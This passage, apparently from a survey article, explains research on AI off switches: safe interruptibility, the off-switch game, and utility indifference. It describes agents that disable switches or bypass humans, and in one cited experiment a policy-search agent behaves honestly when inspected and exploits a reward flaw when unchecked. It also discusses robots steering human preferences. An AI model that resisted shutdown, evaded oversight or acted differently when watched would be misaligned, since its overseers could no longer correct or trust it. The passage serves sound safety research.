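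### An ideal agent in any computable world

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to know whether safe interruptibility was possible in more general environments, where mistakes may be permanent. They used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described in 2011 rather than Hutter's AIXI, the best-known idealised agent for general environments, because AIXI does not explore enough to be sure of learning the best behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which no real computer could run, has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could produce. It finds the first one that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally it acts at random for log t steps, where t is the current time step.

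The original agent starts exploring with probability 1/t, which would force θ to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t). The modified agent raises this probability to roughly 1/√t, which lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). It also keeps to one policy between bouts of exploration, which makes the proof easier.

With these changes, the agent is safely interruptible in the weak form in every deterministic computable environment. In the proof, if a wrong model leads to a noticeably worse policy, some limited sequence of actions will produce an observation that contradicts it. The agent explores in longer and longer bouts, and infinitely many of them contain such a sequence by chance, without an interruption partway through. The agent therefore eventually discards every model that would keep reducing its reward. Because exploration also takes up a shrinking share of its time, its average loss goes to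 zero.

Orseau and Armstrong offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It shows that great planning ability alone need not lead to resistance. But this agent plans as if it will carry out every action, so its plans never allow for an interruption.

### Several agents learning at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions that happen to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never brakes when Bob's car is close, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns to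 tailgate despite the small penalty, because Adam then stops braking. Adam's car still obeys him completely, but on a snowy road he no longer dares to brake. This can happen even if each car runs an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over to this setting, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together often have no guarantee of settling on optimal behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which concerns each step of learning and makes no mention of the final result. The agents must still explore everything while θ rises to 1, and each agent's table must satisfy

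P(new table | current tables, s, a, θ) = P(new table | current tables, s, a).

The probability of interruption must not affect what an agent learns from a step, given the current tables, the state and the action.

If every agent can see what all the others do and keeps a table of joint actions, Q-learning meets this condition, given enough exploration. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, however, so in practice designers often use *independent learners*, which record only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that independent Q-learners fail even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. When the first agent chooses 0, its chance of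 a reward is

(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, that probability is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first agent sees only that action 0 now almost never earns a reward, and it can't tell that someone is forcing its partner's actions.

The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any of them has been interrupted, and to drop those steps from the data. Deleting whole runs caused bias because the deletion depended on where the agent ended up, so it removed bad outcomes and kept good ones. Dropping only the interrupted steps avoids this bias because, given the state and the agents' actions, an interruption is equally likely whatever the outcome.

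Dynamic safe interruptibility is weaker than the original property. Interruptions can still make some states come up more often than others, and if the agents could settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, this may make one pattern more likely. El Mhamdi and colleagues also proved their results for agents that store their learned values in tables. They expected that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggested training it more often on data from long uninterrupted stretches.

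### Algorithms that search for whole policies

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning algorithm could be made safely interruptible so easily. They named *policy search* methods as a doubtful case. These methods adjust the agent's policy directly, and the simplest try out whole policies and keep the ones that get the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt studied the question using a more general model, in which the action the agent carries out may differ, for any reason, from the one its policy chose. The change can depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a policy before letting it run. They proved that Q-learning ignores all such changes, provided that the agent still visits every state and tries every action infinitely often. Simple policy search takes full account of them because it scores each policy by the reward actually received, so it favours policies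 that get around the supervisor.

They also found that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it is safely interruptible. A version of Sarsa with the same update as Safe Sarsa still counts as on-policy, and it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. The outcome depends on whether the learning rule assumes that the agent will carry out the actions it chooses.

In one of their experiments, an agent could do a task either in a simulation or in reality, and the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit in both. Exploiting the flaw in reality paid 3, against 2 for doing the real task honestly. In the simulation, the corresponding rewards were 1 and 0. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task at a cost of 3 to the agent. Langlois and Everitt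 trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same behaviour every time:

- Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places and kept getting caught.
- Ordinary Sarsa retreated to the simulation, where nobody was checking, and exploited the flaw for 1.
- Evolution strategies, a form of policy search, behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

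Langlois and Everitt considered the algorithms with the lowest reward arguably the best to have, because their behaviour made the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies also learned to disable an off switch in a small gridworld test. However, an agent that ignores every change to its actions will also ignore damage to its own motors and do nothing to avoid it.

### Scheduled interruptions and taking back control

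Orseau and Armstrong considered predictable interruptions, such as an hour-long stop at 2 a.m. every night, or one the agent is told about in advance. The agent should not resist, but it should first finish or secure whatever it is doing. A safely interruptible agent has no reason to prepare in this way, because it acts as though nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong thought the problem might need a completely different solution.

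Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) applied the interruption scheme to simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They added a function for when an interruption ends and treated a scheduled interruption as one that starts at a fixed time. Their drones get no advance notice, so the 2 a.m. problem remains. The work also shows that an interruption can cause trouble after it ends. The drones can't see everything around them and rely on a learned memory of the flight so far. That memory keeps updating while a pilot or a safety system steers, and it can be a poor guide when the drone takes over again.

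To measure the damage, Conrad and colleagues ran each simulated flight twice, once with an interruption and once without. With a standard design, the interrupted drone crashed after regaining control in 15% of the pairs, while its uninterrupted twin did not. Three designs that indicated to the drone when somebody had overridden its last action reduced this to between 4% and 6%. The researchers also copied the memory from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted twin, leaving the drone's position unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6%, so the memory does some harm by itself.

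A drone that flies badly after an interruption would fail Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which scores a policy from the history the interruptions produced. But their proof for Q-learning applies to agents that can see the full state of a small world. These drones can't, and they learn by a form of policy search. Conrad and colleagues stopped the algorithm from crediting or blaming the drone's choices for steps someone else steered. The part of the system that estimates future reward still learned from those steps, so the drone could in principle learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions.

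### Agents that can foresee the button

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking but objected to press coverage that presented it as a general solution to the off-switch problem. In his view, the paper deals with agents that repeat what worked and avoid what did not, and its method keeps them from recording an interruption as a bad result. The method changes only what happens after an interruption. An agent that works out in advance that it must keep running to reach its goal has a reason to protect itself before anyone presses the button. Yudkowsky added that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the code making it interruptible would have no reason to keep that code.

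Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent is a partial answer, because it plans far ahead and still does not resist interruption. That depends on its models of the world, which predict what will follow each of its actions but cannot represent someone replacing those actions. A real robot is part of the world it acts in. If its model includes its own body and the wire from the button to its motors, it can predict that a press will stop it. The coffee robot then has the same reason as before to disable its switch, whichever algorithm taught it to make coffee.

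By 2026 some safety guidance used "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that people can halt an AI agent whenever they need to, change its course or undo its actions, and that the agent cannot interfere with their controls. Under this guidance, developers should build those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. The controls are meant to work even if the agent wants to disable them, whereas Orseau and Armstrong tried to keep a learning agent from developing that motive.

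## The off-switch game: deferring because the objective is uncertain

Neither utility indifference nor safe interruptibility gives an agent a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to find one for a robot that knows a person may switch it off but is unsure what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Filan (2021) that their paper began partly as an attempt to bring the ideas in *Corrigibility* into the Berkeley group's framework. It also grew out of Russell's conversations with AI researchers, in which the question of switching machines off kept coming up.

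### One payoff, known only to the human

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and the agent takes it as given. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people may not be able to say what they value, and he proposes building machines on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about those preferences, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

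Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) had already put much the same idea into mathematical form in 2016. It takes a Markov decision process and adds a second player. The human and the robot both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the current state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human cares about. Only the human observes θ, which is fixed throughout the game. The robot starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values θ might have, and the human knows this prior. The robot's success depends on θ, so it has to infer θ from the human's actions.

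CIRL takes its name from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan an example of what can go wrong if a robot adopts that function as its own. After watching a person get up, wash and fetch a coffee, the robot washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In CIRL the robot tries to maximise the human's reward, so once it has learned the routine, it makes the coffee while the person washes.

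Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as though nobody were watching. In CIRL, the human benefits from whatever the robot later does well, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designers adding either as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who performs the task as well as she can on her own does not, in general, give the best demonstration. She can do better by choosing actions that teach the robot more. They also showed that finding the best joint strategy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden from the agent.

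In this framework, the human could teach the robot her preferences in any detail by agreeing on a code with it, for example one in which left and right moves in a maze stand for binary digits. Hadfield-Menell called such codes brittle. If the robot makes a small decoding error, it could act arbitrarily badly, even minimising her utility. A robot that watches her honest attempt to get through the maze learns less, but it relies only on the assumption that people roughly do what they want. The off-switch game applies the same assumption to a single choice.

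### Act, switch off or wait

The game is a CIRL game with one decision. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel room. U is how much better or worse that action would be for the human than switching the robot off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans and wait. If it waits, she either switches it off or lets it proceed. Both players receive the payoffs in the table.

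| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The option of acting at once covers anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the switch. People new to the subject sometimes find it odd that the robot can choose whether anyone can turn it off. Hadfield-Menell replied to Filan that the model has to include an option with no oversight to measure the robot's incentive to avoid oversight.

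Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human can't write down her utility function correctly, so the robot is still somewhat uncertain about it when the game starts. They compared her to a company and the robot to an employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own, so any conflict comes from the difficulty of specifying what she wants. They added that a switch would be useful even if the robot knew her utility function exactly, because she might know something about the world that the robot doesn't and see that its plan would end in disaster.

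The argument works only because the human's choice depends on U. Suppose instead that she lets the robot proceed with a fixed probability q, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], where E again stands for expected value. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot does at least as well by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw the model in *Corrigibility* as essentially this game, since a button press there gives the robot no information about whether its plan is good.

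Uncertainty about its reward gives an agent a reason to accept being switched off only if the agent can learn more about that reward. Otherwise, an agent in a Markov decision process that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct behaves as if it were certain of their average, which is why much of AI research had ignored uncertainty about rewards. An agent that understands why people press off switches can learn about its reward when someone presses one.

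### Why waiting never loses with a rational human

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when it is worth U to her. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] to the robot. If it does not wait, the best it can do is the larger of E[U], from acting, and 0, from switching itself off. The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human lets the action proceed if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. The proof that Δ is then never negative takes four steps:

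1. If the robot waits, the payoff is U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. In other words, it is the larger of U and 0.
2. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as much as U, and it is at least 0.
3. The same must hold on average. Waiting is therefore worth at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ ≥ 0.
4. If the robot thinks U might be negative, waiting is sometimes better than acting and never worse, so it is strictly better on average. If the robot thinks U might be positive, waiting is strictly better than switching off. If it thinks both are possible, Δ > 0 and waiting is the only best move.

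The gain from waiting instead of acting is the harm that the human prevents on average, P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. The gain from waiting instead of switching off is the benefit that the human allows on average, P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Δ is the smaller of these two gains.

Russell gave an example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses to examine the argument. A robot, Robbie, could book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie thinks the room might be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it is worth the midpoint, 10. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the room, and in that case it is worth 30 to her on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth

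0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Robbie gains 8 by asking, which is the 40% chance of a bad room multiplied by the average loss of 20 that Harriet avoids by refusing. Robbie has no reason to switch itself off, since that would be worth 0. Raising the reward for shutdown could make a robot seek its own shutdown, but Robbie leaves the switch working without any special reward.

The argument still holds if the robot is confident. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so that Robbie is 90% sure Harriet will like the room. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Robbie still asks, but now gains only 0.5 by asking.

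Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the human is rational and μ is 10. Then Δ is 3.96 when σ is 20, 0.83 when σ is 10, and 0.04 when σ is 5. Raising μ to 20 while σ is 10 also lowers Δ, to 0.08. If μ is negative, the robot's best guess is that it should switch itself off, and Δ measures what it gains by proposing the action anyway, in case the human wants it. A mean of −10 gives the same values of Δ as a mean of 10.

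As σ approaches 0, so does Δ. If the robot is certain of U, waiting can't improve on its own choice. Suppose the human lets the action proceed with probability π. If U is positive, acting is worth U and waiting is worth πU. If U is negative, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is again worth πU, which is now a loss. So

Δ = −(1 − π)U if U ≥ 0, and Δ = πU if U < 0.

Neither expression can be above 0, and for any U other than 0, each equals 0 only if the human is sure to make the right choice. The equation in *The Off-Switch Game* mistakenly swaps these two cases, and so does the proof of the paper's theorem about imperfect humans. The corollary and the theorem are still correct. A robot that is certain of its objective is at best indifferent to keeping the switch, and if it is sure the action is good, any chance that the human will stop it by mistake gives it a reason to bypass her.

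A robot could also have reasons other than uncertainty to leave a switch alone. If Harriet valued her ability to stop the robot as an end in itself, a robot that served her preferences would have to take that into account even if it had no uncertainty about them. The game leaves this out because its payoffs depend only on whether the action happens.

### Deferring as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their proof to a known result about the value of information. The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Suppose an agent has to choose an action f and can first find out which of several possibilities, E₁, E₂ and so on, is true. Then

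Σ P(Eᵢ) × max E[f | Eᵢ] ≥ max E[f].

The left side is the expected value of learning first and then picking the best action given what was learned, and the right side is the expected value of picking the best action now. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and take the action it would have taken anyway.

In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative. If it had already known, it would have gone ahead when U was positive and switched itself off when U was negative. So when the human presses the switch, she does what the robot would have chosen with her knowledge. This is also why the robot treats a press by her differently from lightning triggering the switch. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the key to the model is the correlation between a press and the action being worse than switching off.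 To have a reason to defer, the robot needs both that correlation and its own uncertainty about U.

Neth doubts that every AI agent would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. One condition is that the agent maximises expected utility. Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may turn down free information because it could be misleading. The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities by *conditionalization*, the standard rule for revising beliefs when new evidence arrives. No efficient method is known for doing this exactly in complex models, so a real machine may reasonably suspect that it will get some updates wrong. Neth argues that any such doubt can, in some situations, make it rational to refuse information. The proof still holds for a robot that fits the model, but these objections make it harder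 to promise that a real robot will always defer.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show that a robot should not always defer. The car should not give the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler would be unlikely to notice a problem with its driving or respond sensibly.

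A case with two outcomes shows how the robot weighs its own chance of error against the human's. Suppose the action is worth +u with probability p, which is more than one half, and −u otherwise. The human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever outcome is true. Acting at once is worth

pu − (1 − p)u = (2p − 1)u.

If the robot waits, the action goes ahead when it is good and she judges correctly, or when it is bad and she misjudges it. Waiting is therefore worth

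p(1 − e)u − (1 − p)eu = (p − e)u.

Waiting is better than acting when p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to

e < 1 − p.

The right side is the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted, so the robot defers only to someone less likely to make a mistake than it is. If p is 0.8, it defers to anyone who errs less than 20% of the time. If p is 0.99, the limit drops to 1%.

If u is 10 and the human errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 80% sure its action is good expects 6 from acting and 7 from waiting, so it waits for her decision. If it is 99% sure, it expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from waiting, so it bypasses her. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident robot becomes harder to stop as its confidence grows.

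The limit can be much stricter when the stakes are uneven. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, there is a 10% chance that Harriet will dislike the room, but Neth finds that Robbie stops asking once her error rate passes about 1.2%. A mistaken refusal costs her 45 on average, while a bad booking costs only 5. With an error rate of e, asking is worth

(1 − e) × 40.5 − e × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41e,

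and this falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when e is greater than 0.5/41.

Neth uses the same case to show that deferring is not quite the same as learning. Suppose Harriet's error rate is 2%. If she refuses, there is still a 16% chance that she would have liked the room, and booking is still worth about 2.8 on average because the benefit of a good room is so much larger than the harm of a bad one. A robot that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would book the room whatever she said, for an expected value of 40, compared with about 39.7 for a robot that has to obey her. Good's theorem covers the robot that listens and then decides, and that robot will always be willing to listen. But if it books the room after she refuses, it has not deferred. With a rational human, the robot would choose to obey, so this difference never shows.

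Harriet's mistakes in this example are equally likely whether she would love the room or only just like it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a *noisily rational* human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She lets the action proceed with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how unreliable the human's choices are. If β is 5 and the action is worth 5 to her, she lets it proceed 73% of the time. With the same β, she lets an action worth 20 proceed 98% of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit her choice becomes a coin toss.

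For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The slope π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of letting the action proceed rises as the action gets better for her. A steep slope means that her decisions depend closely on what is good for her, so the robot can learn from them. The formula multiplies the average slope by σ² to account for how much the robot still has to learn. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The product |μ| Pr(C) is therefore what the robot would expect to lose if those overrides were random.

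The proof uses a property of normal distributions. For a smooth function f,

E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)].

With π in place of f, the left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, and μ E[π(U)] is the loss from her letting the action proceed. Both cases give the formula above.

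The table gives the values when μ and σ are both 10.

| Human | σ² E[π′(U)] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (β = 0) | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| β = 5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 5 | −5 |

As β rises, the human overrides the robot more often and the robot learns less from each override. At β = 5, waiting and acting have the same value. If her choices went against her own interests on average (E[π′(U)] < 0), the robot would never wait for her.

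The break-even point has a simple formula, which follows from the same comparison of errors as in the two-outcome case. Consider an action that might be worth either x or −x, with μ positive. The robot's belief makes x more likely than −x by a factor of exp(2μx/σ²). The human is more likely to choose correctly than wrongly by a factor of exp(x/β). Waiting is better when her factor is larger, and since x appears in both, the answer is the same for every pair of values. The robot therefore waits whenever

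β < σ² / (2|μ|).

The absolute value covers negative means, for which the robot's alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. With μ and σ at 10, the limit is 5, as in the table. Halving σ cuts the limit to a quarter of that, 1.25, so as a robot learns more about what someone wants, her decisions soon have to be much more reliable for it to defer to her. A mean of exactly 0 sets no limit, because the robot's own best guess then favors neither acting nor switching itself off.

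Normal distributions and this kind of error are convenient assumptions that may not fit real people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's best move for any belief and any error rate. Later models of fallible humans also include people who know less than the robot.

### How uncertain should the robot be?

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that making it as uncertain as possible has a drawback. They imagined a designer programming a robot for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how the value of the action varies across customers, and she expects each customer to give the robot a rough indication of the action's value to them. She could keep the robot uncertain by programming it to treat those indications as less reliable than they are.

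"The Off-Switch Game" reports simulations with normally distributed preferences and errors. The robot's incentive to defer rose as it became more uncertain. The robot produced the most value for its customers when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation, which weights each piece of evidence correctly. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful. This loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

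In this game, the human can veto a bad proposal but can't replace it with a good one. Suppose a robot is choosing a restaurant for someone. One restaurant is worth 10 to her and the others are worth −10, and she gives a hint that points to the right one 80% of the time. A robot that follows the hint and then waits for her approval earns 8 on average. If it ignores the hint, proposes a restaurant at random and waits, it earns 5 on average when there are two restaurants and only 1 when there are ten. With two restaurants, ignoring the hint raises the incentive to wait from 2 to 5, so the robot becomes more deferential but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that creating incentives for oversight is likely to get harder as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

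"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one won't get much done. But accurate uncertainty may still leave only a small incentive to wait, like the 0.5 that Robbie gained by asking about a room that Harriet would probably like. The theorem guarantees only that the incentive is above zero, so even a small disadvantage to asking could outweigh it.

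Uncertainty about objectives is also hard to estimate accurately. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because the available methods could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems capable of causing one. He thought the theory showed where research was needed, above all in estimating uncertainty about what people value.

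### Where the robot's information comes from

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that their approach treats the human as the source of information about utility. The robot gains from waiting for her to decide whether to switch it off only if her decision tells it something it does not already know. If it could learn the same thing by reading her diary or studying thousands of similar people, it would no longer have this incentive to wait. The objection known as *fully updated deference* starts from this point.

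"The Off-Switch Game" leaves open whether the robot might manipulate Harriet, the human whose preferences it is learning. It suggests that the robot would have no reason to mislead her about those preferences, since its incentive to wait comes from the value of accurate information. That is plausible within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where her preferences, θ, are fixed and misleading her would only make her decisions less useful to the robot. But real preferences can change, and Neth notes that the robot's proposal might itself change what Harriet wants. A robot rewarded for satisfying her preferences could then gain by steering them towards something easier to satisfy.

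## What the two approaches disagree about

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called Orseau and Armstrong's results on safe interruptibility complementary to their own work on the off-switch game. They looked for situations in which the best policy lets a human turn the robot off, while Orseau and Armstrong looked for conditions under which turning the robot off does not keep it from learning the best policy.

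The two results are compatible when they apply to different stops. A robot could defer to Harriet about booking a hotel room and also learn nothing from being switched off for an hour while an engineer services it. The results conflict when the robot must defer to a press and also learn nothing from it. For Orseau and Armstrong, the best policy is the one that earns the most if nobody interrupts. If nobody ever stops Robbie, asking Harriet first and booking at once both end in a booking, and both are worth 10. Asking is worth 18 only because she may refuse. A robot that treated her refusal as an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense would therefore assign no extra value to asking.

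### Should a press tell the robot anything?

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to treat human interventions as external to its task. In their warehouse example, people stop the robot because it is raining, but the rain has no bearing on whether they want the boxes brought in.

A robot that treated those stops as judgments of its plan would draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it is 80% sure that fetching boxes is good, and assumes that people stop good plans 10% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time. One stop in the rain cuts its confidence to 31%, and a second cuts it to 5%. The robot soon stays indoors, which is the bias that Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent. A better model would fix this, because a robot that knew that rain was the reason for the stops would expect them whether or not the boxes mattered.

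The opposite mistake is to learn nothing from a refusal. If Harriet turns down a hotel because she hates it, a robot that makes this mistake will propose the same hotel next time. In the off-switch game, her refusal is evidence about what she wants, and a robot playing a longer version of the game could use it to make a better proposal.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an arrangement between the two approaches. It models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the human tells the robot her preferences between acts and separately signals whether she wants it to shut down. The signal works as an emergency stop, and the value of obeying it does not depend on the task. The robot can then learn about the task from the human's preferences and obey the shutdown signal without inferring anything from it.

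### One booking, two robots

The hotel example also shows how differently the two robots value the switch. Both believe the room is worth between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely, and both know that Harriet will refuse a room worth less than 0. Robbie, the robot from the off-switch game, expects a value of 18 if the switch works and 10 if he disables it and books the room.

The other robot has Armstrong's compensation. When Harriet refuses, it gets credit for what it would have expected if her signal had failed and the booking had gone through. She refuses only bad rooms, which are worth −20 on average, so with a working switch the robot expects

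0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10.

This is the same as the robot expects without the switch. The compensation deducts points for the bad bookings that Harriet prevented, which cancels the 8 points that her veto is worth. Harriet does equally well with either robot while the switch works, since the deduction appears only in the robot's calculations. The difference matters when the robot can affect the switch.

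If disabling the switch loses 1 unit of utility, both robots leave it alone. If disabling it gains 1, perhaps by saving a little time, the compensated robot disables it and Robbie does not. Robbie would disable it only for a gain of more than 8. He would also give up as much as 8 to have a broken switch repaired, while the compensated robot would give up nothing. Robbie therefore comes closer to meeting the 2015 requirement that a corrigible agent repair its safety measures.

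However, his incentive to keep the switch can be small. If the range is −10 to 90, the switch is worth only 0.5 to him, so he would also disable it for a gain of 1.

The correction term in *Corrigibility* gives a stranger result, because it credits the robot with the average value of the rooms Harriet accepts. The robot therefore expects 30 with a working switch and 10 without one. It would give up as much as 20 to keep a switch worth only 8 to Harriet, which is another case of managing the news.

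Suppose Robbie is certain the booking is worth 10, and Harriet presses the switch at random 40% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to Robbie and booking is worth 10, so he will disable the switch if doing so reduces his payoff by less than 4. The robot in the first section, which had the same numbers and no uncertainty about its goal, was in the same position. The compensated robot gets a credit of 10 for each press, so it expects 10 whether or not it disables the switch, and it leaves the switch alone if disabling it would reduce its payoff by any amount.

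| Situation | Compensated robot: switch working / disabled | Robbie: switch working / disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Room worth −40 to 60, Harriet judges correctly | 10 / 10 | 18 / 10 |
| The same, but disabling costs 1 | 10 / 9 | 18 / 9 |
| The same, but disabling gains 1 | 10 / 11 | 18 / 11 |
| Robot certain of 10, Harriet presses at random | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
| The same, but disabling costs 1 | 10 / 9 | 6 / 9 |

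This failure does not require Robbie to be certain. If he still thought the room might be worth anything from −40 to 60, he would expect the same 6 from waiting and 10 from booking, because random presses contain no information about the room.

Indifference does better here only if the robot is wrong about the booking. If the booking is worth 10, Harriet gets 10 from the robot that bypasses her and an average of 6 from the one that doesn't. If the robot is certain but wrong, and the booking is worth −50, she loses 50 with the first robot and an average of 30 with the second. People want an off switch largely for cases like the second, and the compensated robot is indifferent to the switch in both.

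A theorem by Elliott Thornley helps explain the difference. As Thorstad presents it, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or make a press less likely. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself.

Utility indifference avoids both results by making the two prospects equally good. Robbie leaves the switch alone even though he prefers a booking to being switched off. The theorem applies to choices that change only the chance of a press, but Robbie's choice also changes what happens when nobody presses. The bookings that go ahead are worth 30 on average if the switch works, because Harriet has stopped the bad ones, and 10 if it is disabled. When she presses at random, the average is 10 in both cases, and Robbie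 behaves as the theorem predicts.

### What each guarantee relies on

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function. Interruptions don't bias what a Q-learning robot learns, whether or not the reward is correct. But if the reward is wrong, the robot will learn the wrong task and return to it after every interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed less, since they offered indifference methods for agents whose reward might be dangerous.

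Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that Harriet can't write her utility function down correctly. The robot's uncertainty is meant to allow for her errors, but its designers still have to give it a sensible range of utility functions to consider, and they can get that wrong too.

Neither kind of indifference depends on Harriet's judgment. She can press the button by mistake, for a bad reason or for no reason, and the robot's incentives stay the same. This means the robot can't tell a good instruction from a malicious one by considering what the instruction implies about the plan. Orseau and Armstrong intended designers to limit who could interrupt the agent by specifying which signals count, such as a message with a special digital signature.

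Most of what indifference requires is inside the agent. The compensation has to match the agent's own estimates and survive any changes the agent makes to itself, even though the agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it. A safely interruptible learner needs the right update rule and enough exploration. Robbie, by contrast, has a reason to preserve the part of himself that defers, because he would expect to lose 8 if he rewrote his software so that he always booked at once.

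Robbie still needs well-calibrated uncertainty about the objective and a reasonably rational human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Thornley has proposed an agent that would need no such uncertainty. Its preferences are incomplete and leave it neutral between longer and shorter futures.

### An off-switch test from 2017

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the problem into a small computer test. An agent moves one cell at a time through a warehouse, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 when it reaches a goal. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor with a cell that interrupts the agent half the time, holding it in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, but that makes its route longer.

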